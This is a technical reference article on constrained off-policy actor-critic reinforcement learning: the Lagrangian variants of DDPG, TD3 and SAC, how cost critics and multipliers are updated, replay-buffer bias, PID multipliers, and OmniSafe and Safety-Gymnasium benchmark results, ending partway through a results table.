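# Off-policy Lagrangian actor-critics: constrained variants of SAC, TD3 and DDPG

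## Constrained reinforcement learning and learning from stored experience

Off-policy Lagrangian actor-critics are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a limit on average. The algorithms extend three older ones, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which train repeatedly on stored experience and so need fewer new trials. This matters in robotics, where a trial takes time and can break something. However, estimates learned from old data are often wrong, and errors in the estimated cost can lead the agent to exceed the limit.

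### A robot with a speed limit

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. At every time step, its controller receives the state s, which includes joint angles and velocities, and outputs an action a, which consists of eight torques. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions, and it may involve chance. After each action, the simulator returns a reward r, which grows with forward speed, and a cost c. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the cost in such tasks as 1 for each time step above a fixed speed and 0 otherwise. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists a speed threshold of 2.6222 metres per second for Ant.

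Rewards and costs t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later ones count for less than immediate ones and an endless sum stays finite. Q_r(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, and Q_c(s, a) is the same sum for costs.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines these elements: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward, the cost, the discount factor and a cost limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

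maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] over π, subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d,

where E averages over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there.

Experimenters usually set the cost limit per episode, which is one run of the simulator from start to reset. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark suite that contains the Ant task, sets it at 25. An Ant episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the robot may exceed its speed limit in 2.5 per cent of them. Q_c is on a different scale because it discounts future costs. If cost accrues evenly, 25 per episode is 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted total of about 2.5 with γ = 0.99, so experimenters have to convert either the estimate or the limit before comparing them.

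The constraint also limits only the average number of speeding steps per episode. A policy that speeds for 25 steps in every episode satisfies it, and so does one that doesn't speed in nine episodes but speeds for 250 steps in the tenth.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The standard treatment replaces the constraint with a price. It defines the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[Q_r] − λ(E[Q_c] − d),

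in which the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, the limit drops out of the policy's problem and ordinary reinforcement learning remains, with r − λc in place of the reward. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm searches for it. It improves the policy for the current λ, then changes λ in proportion to the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[Q_c] − d)),

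where η is a small step size. With λ = 0, Ant learns to run as fast as it can and breaks its limit at almost every step. The multiplier climbs until speeding costs more than it earns. Once the robot runs slowly enough to fall below the limit, λ comes down again. Because the policy is the "primal" variable of the optimisation and λ the "dual" one, the literature calls this alternation a primal-dual method.

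For any λ, the maximum of L over all policies is at least as large as the best reward achievable within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound, and the duality gap is the remaining difference between the bound and the true optimum. Non-convex problems can have a positive gap, and a CMDP is non-convex in its policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, which is Slater's condition.

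The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in this measure. The set of attainable measures is convex, because any weighted average of two policies' measures is itself the measure of some policy. In these terms, the constrained problem is a linear program, and linear programs of this kind have no duality gap. The argument requires fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with an uncertain transition model in which the gap is positive.

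A zero duality gap is a result about optimal values, and it does not guarantee that a neural network trained by gradient steps will reach a good policy. Paternain and colleagues show that a gap returns when the network can imitate any policy only to within an error ε, though this gap shrinks in proportion to ε/(1 − γ). Common policy networks are less flexible because they output only a mean action and sometimes a variance, so they cannot represent arbitrary distributions. The convergence proof also assumes that, for every λ, the learner finds a policy within a fixed distance δ of the best one before λ changes. Practical algorithms take a few small gradient steps instead, and nobody can measure δ for a deep network. In the paper's test, a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap effectively vanished when the researchers solved the policy problem exactly at each λ. With a single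 policy-gradient step, it shrank more slowly and only came close to zero.

A deeper obstacle is that, even if every step is exact, there may be no multipliers that single out the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves among three places. From its base the agent must go to place 1 or place 2, and from either of these it may stay put or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each of the two places, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. These are minimum requirements, so the multipliers λ1 and λ2 act here as bonuses for time spent at places 1 and 2. The best policy tosses a fair coin between the permitted moves. But if both bonuses are below 1, the agent does best to return to base whenever it can. If one bonus exceeds both 1 and the other bonus,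 the agent does best to stay at that place forever. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only at λ1 = λ2 = 1, where every other policy is optimal too.

The multipliers in this example keep rising and falling, and the policy flips from one extreme to the other. The time average satisfies the requirements, but no individual policy does. In a primal-dual run of 400,000 rollouts, the policy switched roughly 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier had crossed 1, because the learner first had to relearn its behaviour while the multiplier kept growing. In general, one cannot stop such a run at a chosen iteration and assume that the current policy is close to optimal, which is a problem for anyone who trains a robot and then wants to use the final network.

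Later theory has narrowed this problem. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all past policies. Using the mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and drawing one at random, and the one drawn might violate the limit badly. They prove that the final policy converges for a method that adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update. Given an accurate starting policy, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Their proofs cover policies stored as tables and log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features. The proofs do not cover deep networks with learned cost estimates, so evidence for the algorithms built on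 DDPG, TD3 and SAC has to come from experiments.

### Actors, critics and the replay buffer

An actor-critic method trains two kinds of network, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates Q. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimate. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) traces the design to policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. Running either step to completion takes too much computation on large problems, so actor-critic methods alternate between small steps of each.

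The critic cannot wait for an infinite sum of rewards to arrive. It learns from a bootstrapped target, which combines one observed reward with the critic's own estimate for what follows:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy proposes there. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Because y contains the critic's own estimate, errors can spread from one state to another, and every update to the critic also changes the target. To slow these changes, the algorithm computes y from a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights slowly follow the original's as a moving average.

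On-policy algorithms, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), need new data for nearly every policy update. Off-policy algorithms keep their data in a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′), to which a constrained algorithm adds the cost c. Each update draws a random batch from it. Old transitions stay useful because Q(s, a) is defined for any action, whoever chose it, and because a′ comes from the current policy even when s′ is old. However, the buffer reflects the states that earlier policies visited. Where the current policy goes somewhere new, the critic has little to learn from and may be badly wrong. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the combination of off-policy learning with large neural networks as a major challenge for stability. (Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a free textbook, introduces replay and target networks for readers who want a longer treatment.)

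Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the simplest of the three algorithms. Its actor outputs one action per state, and a single critic estimates that action's value. The algorithm explores by adding noise to the action before the robot executes it. By 2018 DDPG had a reputation for being hard to stabilise and sensitive to its hyperparameters, which Haarnoja and colleagues attribute to the interplay between the deterministic actor and the critic. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with the highest estimated value, it also learns to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates.

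TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) keeps DDPG's deterministic actor and makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the smaller of their values in the target, which counters overestimation of reward but biases cost estimates downward, which is unsafe. It updates the actor less often than the critics, so the actor learns from somewhat more stable estimates. It also adds a little noise to the next action a′ when computing the target, so a narrow false peak in the critic has less influence.

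SAC, the soft actor-critic, has a random actor. Its network typically outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution from which the algorithm draws the action. The objective adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step:

r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)),

where the entropy H measures how random the policy is in state s and the temperature α sets the weight of that randomness. The bonus enters the critic's target as well, which becomes r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]. Implementations commonly take twin critics over from TD3. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a badly chosen α could ruin performance, since the right value depends on the scale of the rewards, and they introduced a rule that adjusts α automatically until the average entropy matches a target. In a constrained version the scale no longer stays put, because λ keeps changing the effective reward.

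### Why errors in the cost critic matter more

A constrained version needs a reward critic and a cost critic, which do not have to be accurate in the same way. If the reward critic overestimates every action in a state by 100, the ranking of the actions and the actor's gradient stay the same. Wu and colleagues make the general point that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, provided they rank the actions correctly.

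The cost estimate must also fall on the correct side of the limit d, because the multiplier update compares the two. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the true cost is 24 and the estimate is 26. The policy is safe, but λ rises and pushes it to give up reward unnecessarily. If the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, λ falls even though the policy is exceeding the limit. In both cases, an error of two units moves λ in the wrong direction, and the actor then trains with the wrong penalty weight.

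Persistent bias in the cost critic is worse than temporary error. If the critic underestimates cost by a constant b, the multiplier λ stops changing when the estimate equals the limit d, but the true cost is then d + b. Further training will not remove the excess while the bias remains. Updating λ from costs measured in recent episodes can avoid this problem, but the actor is still trained using Q_c, so errors in the relative costs Q_c assigns to actions can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues conclude that off-policy methods are less suited to primal-dual training than on-policy methods, and say this is why most earlier primal-dual methods were on-policy, even though on-policy methods need far more trials.

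### Speed limits and hazards

Most of the evidence about these algorithms comes from two families of simulated tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. In the velocity tasks, legged and swimming robots earn reward for moving forward under a speed limit. The limit is 0.7402 for the one-legged Hopper, 2.3415 for the two-legged Walker2d and 1.4119 for Humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions to Hopper's three. Reward and cost conflict directly, and the source of cost never moves.

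Navigation tasks are less predictable. A robot crosses a flat area to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is either Point, which has one actuator for turning and one for driving, or Car, which has two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, a new goal appears at a random position after each success. The robot incurs a cost when it enters zones called hazards, and some layouts add fragile vases or moving objects called gremlins. In Button2, the robot has to find the correct one of four buttons while avoiding both hazards and gremlins. The cost can be a simple count, but *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* makes it proportional to how deep the robot enters a hazard.

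On-policy results from Ji and colleagues illustrate how much harder it is to satisfy constraints on navigation tasks than on velocity tasks. On the Ant velocity task, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 5,900 at a cost of 944 per episode. PPO-Lag, the same algorithm with a multiplier, reduced the cost to 5 and kept a reward of 3,222. On the easier Goal navigation task with the Point robot, PPO-Lag lost more than half of the reward, earning 12.5 against 26.3, and still incurred a cost of 37.6 against the limit of 25. Ji and colleagues report that all their constrained algorithms stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, although their table shows exceptions, including PPO-Lag on Swimmer with a cost of 27.7. They link the stronger oscillation on the navigation tasks to the randomness of those tasks.

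Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable even when the task names match. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* makes the simulator's time step in navigation 2.5 times as long as the original to speed up learning, following earlier work including that of Wu and colleagues. The robot then covers more ground per decision, so the cost per episode doesn't mean quite the same thing as in the original suite.

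## How DDPG, TD3 and SAC are given a cost critic and a multiplier

DDPG-Lag, TD3-Lag and SAC-Lag keep the training loops of their parent algorithms and make two short additions, a cost critic and a rule for updating the multiplier λ. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, implements all three on one shared loop, and its code specifies details that published formulas often omit.

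### One training iteration

The robot first takes random actions for a set number of steps, which puts some data in the replay buffer before any network trains. Each iteration after that proceeds as follows.

1. The actor controls the robot for one or more steps, exploring as in the parent algorithm.
2. The algorithm stores each transition (s, a, r, c, s′) in the replay buffer, together with a flag e. The flag is 1 if the episode terminated there, for instance because the robot fell over. It is 0 otherwise, even if the episode ran out of time.
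3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and trains the reward critic or critics, then the cost critic.
4. It trains the actor on the same batch and moves the target networks slightly towards the trained ones. For TD3's less frequent actor updates, DI-engine, another library, gives a recommended rate of one for every two critic updates.
5. It updates λ.

Suppose the batch contains a transition in which Ant was speeding, so c = 1, and the target network predicts a further cost of 2.4 from the next state on. With γ = 0.99, the cost critic's target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.4 ≈ 3.38. If the critic currently predicts 3.0, training raises the prediction a little.

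The actor is then trained to trade off the two critics' estimates. For example, sprinting in some state might have Q_r = 300 and Q_c = 3.4, while trotting has Q_r = 280 and Q_c = 1.4. Sprinting then earns 20 more units of discounted reward but incurs 2 more units of discounted cost. Training pushes the actor towards sprinting if λ is below 10 and towards trotting if λ is above 10.

### The losses of the three variants

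All three variants train the cost critic by minimising the batch average of

(Q_c(s, a) − y_c)², where y_c = c + γ(1 − e)Q̄_c(s′, a′).

The bar marks a target network. The reward critics minimise the same expression with a reward target y_r. The basic actor loss, which SAC-Lag extends with an entropy term, is

E[−Q_r(s, π(s)) + λQ_c(s, π(s))] / (1 + λ).

The table shows where the variants differ. It leaves out the averages and the states to save space.

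| | DDPG-Lag | TD3-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward critics | one | two | two |
| Next action a′ in y_r | the actor's output | the target actor's output plus clipped noise | a random draw from the policy |
| Reward target y_r | r + γ(1 − e)Q̄_r | r + γ(1 − e) min(Q̄_r1, Q̄_r2) | r + γ(1 − e)[min(Q̄_r1, Q̄_r2) − α log π(a′)] |
| Cost critics | one | one | one |
| Next action a′ in y_c | the actor's output | the actor's output, without noise | a random draw from the policy |
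| Actor loss × (1 + λ) | −Q_r + λQ_c | −Q_r1 + λQ_c | α log π(a) − min(Q_r1, Q_r2) + λQ_c |

SAC-Lag also trains its temperature, by minimising α(−log π(a) − H₀), where H₀ is the target entropy.

In OmniSafe, TD3 replaces DDPG's reward-critic update with its own but inherits the cost-critic update unchanged, so noise on the next action smooths the reward estimate but not the cost estimate. The actor is trained to choose actions with high Q_r and low Q_c, so it can be drawn to a narrow false peak in Q_r or a narrow false dip in Q_c. TD3-Lag guards only against the false peak. Its single cost critic does avoid the downward bias of twin critics.

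SAC-Lag includes the entropy bonus in the reward target but not in the cost target. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) describe this explicitly in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*. They study robots that have to meet requirements with deadlines, such as visiting each of two regions at least once every few steps. Their constraint sets a minimum on a second reward instead of the usual maximum on a cost, so the signs are reversed, but the construction is the same. Without the entropy bonus, the second critic estimates the constrained quantity itself, which is needed to update the multiplier.

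OmniSafe's documentation of these algorithms differs slightly from its code. *Lagrange Algorithms* gives the same actor loss, −Q_r + λQ_c, for all three variants and describes Q_r as the smaller of two reward critics. In the code, DDPG-Lag has only one reward critic, and TD3-Lag uses only the first of its two to train the actor. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), which extends SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag with a term that guides the actor towards lower-cost actions, describes TD3 in the same way. Only OmniSafe's SAC-Lag takes the minimum, and it adds an entropy term that the documented formula omits. The documented formulas for all three variants also omit the division by 1 + λ.

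### Dividing the actor's loss by 1 + λ

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. The reward's weight is 1/(1 + λ) and the cost's is λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 the actor trains on reward alone, at λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 9 the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9.

For a fixed λ, the division doesn't change which policy is best, because it scales the whole loss by a positive constant. In the example above, trotting still becomes better than sprinting at λ = 10. But the division does change the size of the gradient. Without it, a multiplier that climbs from 1 to 99 makes the cost part of the gradient 99 times as large, so the actor takes larger steps just when the policy is violating its limit. With the division, the cost part can at most double over the same range.

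How much this matters depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so it compensates for a slow drift in λ but less well for a sudden jump. OmniSafe divides the actor loss in all three variants, and Liu and colleagues do so in their final actor loss, but Ikemoto and Ushio do not. A learning rate tuned for the divided loss may therefore not suit the undivided one, or vice versa.

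### From an episode limit to a discounted limit

The rough conversion of 25 per episode to a discounted limit of about 2.5 is one case of a general formula. It spreads the permitted cost d evenly over the T steps of an episode and then discounts it:

d′ = (d/T)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = d(1 − γ^T)/((1 − γ)T).

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, γ^T is only 0.00004, so the shorter formula d/((1 − γ)T) gives practically the same answer as the full one. For an episode of 100 steps, the full formula converts a limit of 25 to 15.8, while the shorter one leaves it at 25. The choice between them depends partly on the flag e. If e stays 0 when time runs out, as in OmniSafe, the critic learns to predict costs beyond the end of the episode, so the shorter formula fits better.

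Both formulas assume that cost accrues evenly, but a real policy's cost may not. A robot that speeds for exactly 25 steps per episode meets the limit, but its discounted cost depends on when it speeds. Measured from the start of the episode, that cost is 22 (almost nine times d′) if the robot speeds in the first 25 steps, and 0.001 if it speeds in the last 25. Averaging over all the states in the episode reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. The average discounted cost is 0.3 for early speeding and 2.5 for late speeding.

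The implementations handle the conversion in different ways:

- OmniSafe does not convert, and doesn't need to. It compares the undiscounted cost of whole episodes with the episode limit.
- Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, use the short formula. They set a limit of 0.025 per step, which they explain as 25 in 1,000, and divide it by 1 − γ.
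- Ikemoto and Ushio choose the threshold directly on the discounted scale and treat it as a setting to tune.
- Liu and colleagues compare Q_c with d in their formula for λ, and list limits of 25, 15 and 5 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Anyone who implements the formula with those limits has to convert them first. Entering 25 unconverted would allow about 250 speeding steps per episode.

### Which cost moves the multiplier

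The multiplier update needs an estimate of the current policy's cost, and there are several ways to get one.

OmniSafe uses recent episodes for DDPG-Lag, TD3-Lag and SAC-Lag alike. It records the total cost of each training episode, averages these totals over a window whose length the user sets, and subtracts the limit. The cost critic plays no part in the multiplier update. The user can also set an upper bound on λ and a number of warm-up epochs during which λ stays at its initial value. (An epoch here is a fixed number of environment steps.)

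Measured costs keep the critic's bias out of the update, but they are noisy. The benchmark settings in OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* give each epoch 2,000 steps, or two episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average of two episodes has a standard error of 14, more than half the limit. Averaging 50 episodes reduces the error to below 3, but the oldest episode is then 50,000 steps old, which is 5% of a million-step run. The policy may have changed a lot since then.

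The timing of the updates makes the noise worse. OmniSafe updates λ after every round of network training, but a new episode cost arrives only when an episode ends. If the algorithm trains after each step, the same average can enter 1,000 updates in a row, so one high-cost episode can raise λ repeatedly before the next episode ends. The costs also come from training episodes, in which DDPG and TD3 act with exploration noise, so λ enforces the cost limit on the noisy policy. The noiseless policy used in deployment may have a higher or lower episode cost.

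The alternative is to ask the cost critic. Liu and colleagues write the multiplier's loss as

λ E[d − Q_c(s, π(s))],

where the average runs over states in a batch from the replay buffer. Minimising it raises λ when the average predicted cost exceeds d. This signal is available at every update and is much smoother, because it averages over many states and the critic itself changes slowly. However, it passes any bias in the critic straight on to λ, which is the weakness that Wu and colleagues stress in primal-dual training. The states in the batch are also old.

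Ikemoto and Ushio avoid the old states by evaluating their critic only at the states in which episodes begin. The simulator chooses those states, so their distribution stays the same however the policy changes. This version is also the closest to the formal constraint as Liu and colleagues state it, which averages over initial states. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, everything after the first 300 steps carries about 5 per cent of the total weight, so speeding in the second half of a 1,000-step episode hardly affects the multiplier. The critic's prediction at the start of the episode also depends on a long chain of bootstrapped targets. Initial states therefore suit short tasks better than long ones.

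Learning rates for λ do not carry over between these signals. An excess of 10 per episode is about 1 on the discounted scale, so with plain gradient steps the same η moves λ ten times as fast in OmniSafe as it would with a critic signal. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large learning rate or initial value for λ can greatly reduce the reward, and a small one can leave the constraint violated. With Adam, which OmniSafe lets the user select for λ, the size of the excess matters less, and a sustained violation of 100 may raise λ hardly faster than one of 10. The PID multiplier changes the update rule so that λ also responds to the violation's current size and rate of change.

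### Old states in the batch

A critic signal can mislead even if the critic is perfect. Q_c(s, π(s)) is the cost that the current policy would incur from state s on, but the batch contains states that earlier policies reached. If an earlier policy ran the Ant too fast, the buffer contains many states in which the robot is moving at high speed. The current policy would need several steps to slow down from those states, and each step would count as a violation, even though the current policy never reaches those states itself.

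Suppose half the batch comes from the current policy, with an average Q_c of 2, and half from an older, riskier policy, with an average of 4. The batch average is 3, which is above the discounted limit of 2.5, so λ rises even though the current policy complies. The robot then gives up reward to reduce a cost that is already below the limit. More generally, if w is the share of states from the older policy, the batch average is 2 + 2w, and λ rises whenever w exceeds 0.25.

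The reverse case is more dangerous. After a long cautious phase, the buffer is full of slow, safe states from which the current policy would incur a cost of only 1. The policy has since sped up, and in the states it now visits Q_c averages 3.5, which corresponds to about 35 violations per episode. A batch with equal numbers of slow and fast states averages 2.25, which is below the limit of 2.5, so λ falls and the policy speeds up further. λ starts to rise only once fast states make up more than 60 per cent of the batch.

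The current policy usually supplies much less than half of a replay batch. Halfway through a run of a million steps, if the buffer has discarded nothing, the latest 10,000 steps make up 2 per cent of the data. The multiplier then responds to an average over the whole history of training. This delay tends to make λ overshoot, so that it keeps rising after the policy has become safe and keeps falling after it has become unsafe. A smaller buffer shortens the delay but gives up some of the stored experience that makes off-policy learning sample-efficient.

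Ikemoto and Ushio first train their agent only to satisfy the constraint, deliberately filling the buffer with compliant behaviour. Such behaviour is hard to find by chance, and the critics need examples of it. In a second phase, they add the reward. If the multiplier were updated from replayed states, these safe examples could make the current policy look safer than it is, which is the dangerous error described above. Ikemoto and Ushio avoid this by updating the multiplier from initial states and using the safe examples to train the critics.

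Other methods correct the signal with recent cost measurements. COX-Q keeps a buffer of them. Liu and colleagues use costs from the current epoch to centre the critic's predictions when they search for lower-cost actions. They caution that the two averages in this correction come from different state distributions and cover different remaining horizons, so their difference is not an unbiased estimate of the critic's error.

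### Fresh costs and replayed data in a trust-region method

Kim and Oh address the same mismatch without a multiplier. At each update, their method, off-policy TRC, looks for the best policy that meets the constraint within a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move. The constraint is on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes. They assume that the discounted cost is normally distributed, so CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is about 1.65 for q = 0.125. For q = 1 it is zero, which leaves the ordinary constraint on the mean.

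To predict the cost of a candidate policy π′, they combine two kinds of data:

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E_μ[(π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) A_C(s, a)].

The method estimates J_C(π), the mean discounted cost of the current policy π, from steps that π has just taken. The second term predicts how the cost would change under the candidate policy π′, and it can use the whole buffer, which holds data from earlier policies μ. A_C(s, a) is the additional cost of taking action a in state s, compared with π's average in that state. The ratio π′/μ gives more weight to stored actions that π′ is more likely to choose. The method uses a similar formula for the squared cost, from which it computes the standard deviation.

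OmniSafe's Lagrangian variants are similar in that they update λ from recent episodes, while the actor learns the relative cost of actions from the buffer. However, they do not reweight the stored actions. This ratio would not work unchanged for DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag, because it requires the probability density of an action under the new policy, and a deterministic actor does not provide one.

The ratio corrects for old actions but not for old states, since the average still runs over the states that μ visited. Kim and Oh prove that the remaining error is bounded by a term proportional to the product of two distances, from π′ to μ and from π′ to π. They therefore shrink the trust region as the buffer grows out of date. Let δ be the full size of the region and D the divergence between the buffer's policies and the current one. The next update may use all of δ if D is zero, 38 per cent of it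 if D equals δ, and 8 per cent if D is ten times δ. Learning slows when the replay data are least reliable, whereas the Lagrangian variants keep training at the same rate.

To test the correction, Kim and Oh fed replayed data to the older on-policy version of their method as if the data were fresh. It violated the constraint more often than off-policy TRC, and they attribute this to errors in the predicted cost. The comparison supports their explanation fairly directly, because the two methods differ mainly in how they treat old data.

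Kim and Oh also ran broader comparisons on two locomotion tasks, three navigation tasks and a simulated wheeled robot called Jackal. Off-policy TRC had the best scores and the fewest total violations, whether it constrained CVaR or the mean. The score is reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so it strongly favours cautious policies. One baseline, an off-policy Lagrangian method, learned to stand still on some tasks. Kim and Oh blame the instability of Lagrangian training, but that baseline also lacks the trust region and the reweighting, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. On the physical Jackal, both the off-policy and on-policy versions completed ten episodes without a violation. This confirms that the policy transfers from simulation but doesn't show whether replay helps.

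Kim and Oh also varied the amount of data on the Point robot's Goal task. Raising the batch from 2,000 to 10,000 steps reduced total violations during training from about 85,000 to 28,000, but it also lowered the reward from 17.1 to 14.6. They expected more fresh data per update to reduce violations as well, because it makes the estimate of the current cost more accurate. The totals support this only weakly, with 42,945 violations at 500 new steps per update, 45,238 at 1,000 and 39,407 at 2,000. Buffer length had little effect between 50,000 and 100,000 steps, but a buffer of 20,000 led to somewhat more violations. These buffers are short compared with a run of a million steps, so the experiment does not show how well the correction would work with much older data.

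## Nine variants on ten tasks: the OmniSafe results

The OmniSafe benchmark covers nine variants of DDPG, TD3 and SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each algorithm has a version without a constraint, one with the gradient-updated multiplier described above, and one with a PID multiplier, which also responds to the current size of a violation and to rising cost. The cost limit was 25 per episode on every task.

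Six of the tasks are velocity tasks, with the robots Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid, Swimmer and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a speed limit of 3.2096 metres per second. The other four tasks are navigation tasks, in which the robots Point and Car each perform Goal and Circle. In Circle, the robot earns reward for driving round a circle and incurs cost for leaving a permitted area.

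Training lasted one million steps, or about 1,000 full episodes, on five of the velocity tasks, and three million steps on Humanoid and the navigation tasks. After one million steps on Humanoid, the off-policy algorithms did not violate the limit, and the developers thought this might mean the robot had not learned to run properly. On the navigation tasks, they expected the critics to need more data because the layouts are so random. Their script for the velocity tasks launches five runs per variant with different random seeds, which determine the initial networks and other chance events. Judging by the published costs, the results appear to include fewer runs.

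### The PID multiplier

A PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering, combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used one to set λ. At update k, the rule takes the measured episode cost J_k and computes

- the violation, Δ_k = J_k − d
- its accumulated sum, I_k = max(0, I_(k−1) + Δ_k)
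- the rise in cost, D_k = max(0, J_k − J_(k−1))
- the multiplier, λ_k = max(0, K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D D_k).

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. If K_P and K_D are zero, only the integral term remains, and the rule is the ordinary gradient update with step size K_I.

The integral term removes lasting violations because λ keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. But it reacts late, so λ peaks just as the policy becomes compliant. The excessive penalty then pushes the cost far below the limit, λ slowly declines, and the cycle can start again.

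The proportional term damps these swings because it grows and shrinks with the violation. It cannot replace the integral term because it is zero at the limit, where λ must still be positive to keep Ant from speeding. The derivative term is zero when the cost is falling. When the cost is rising, it raises λ even below the limit, which can prevent an overshoot.

Suppose the episode cost rises from 20 to 60 and falls back again, with d = 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The multipliers are then:

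| Episode cost | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, integral term only | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| λ, all three terms | 0 | 3.65 | 6.00 | 2.15 | 0.10 |

The PID multiplier peaks at the same time as the cost and falls almost to zero once the policy meets the cost limit. The integral-only multiplier peaks one update later and is still close to its peak at the end.

A larger K_I also speeds up the response. When Stooke and colleagues raised K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 on a button-pressing task with a twelve-jointed walking robot, the oscillations disappeared, but λ jumped between extremes and the reward fell. With K_I at 0.001, adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept the reward high. In all four tasks they studied, a proportional term reduced total violations as long as K_I was below 0.1. These experiments used the on-policy algorithm PPO.

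Two years later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, tested an off-policy Lagrangian method without the PID rule. They compared a TD3 version with four other constrained methods on two simulated driving tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit close to zero. In the simpler task, the car had to stay below 1.5 metres per second. Unconstrained TD3 was speeding at almost every step. The Lagrangian method reduced the cost to 7.3 per episode of up to 500 steps, but it earned the lowest reward of the five constrained methods, 566. A fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit did better on both, with a reward of 685 and a cost of 5.4. In the traffic task, the two methods reached their destinations about equally often, but the Lagrangian method incurred a cost of 9.2, against 4.3 for the fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that oscillations in λ disturbed training and that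 a high learning rate for λ could ruin performance, so they set that rate to a thirtieth of the actor's. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still found large cost oscillations in Lagrangian methods.

OmniSafe's PID code smooths the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages because episode costs are noisy. The formula in its documentation adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous λ, but the code replaces λ with their sum. Implementing the documented formula therefore gives a different algorithm, in which even the proportional term accumulates and its effect remains after the violation ends. The user can set an upper bound on λ, but the code applies it only if two normalisation options are both off. Even then, the bound does not limit the integral, so after a long violation λ can stay at the bound for some time after the policy has become safe.

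Off-policy training complicates the rule further. If the PID variants reuse the same episode cost for many updates, as OmniSafe's SAC-Lag does, the integral term adds the same violation many times, while the proportional term does not grow with repetition. The derivative term is close to zero for most updates and jumps when an episode with a higher cost ends. Gains that work for PPO may therefore work badly for off-policy algorithms.

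Names can also mislead. In FSRL, another library, the agent called SAC-Lag uses a PID multiplier, so its scores correspond to SAC-PID in OmniSafe.

### Rewards and costs after training

The table gives selected results from OmniSafe. Each cell contains the mean reward, followed by the mean cost per test episode and its standard deviation.

| Task | Parent | Unconstrained | Gradient multiplier | PID multiplier |
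|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SAC | 5,456; 943 ± 48 | 1,897; 5.7 ± 7.8 | 1,941; 13.7 ± 7.2 |
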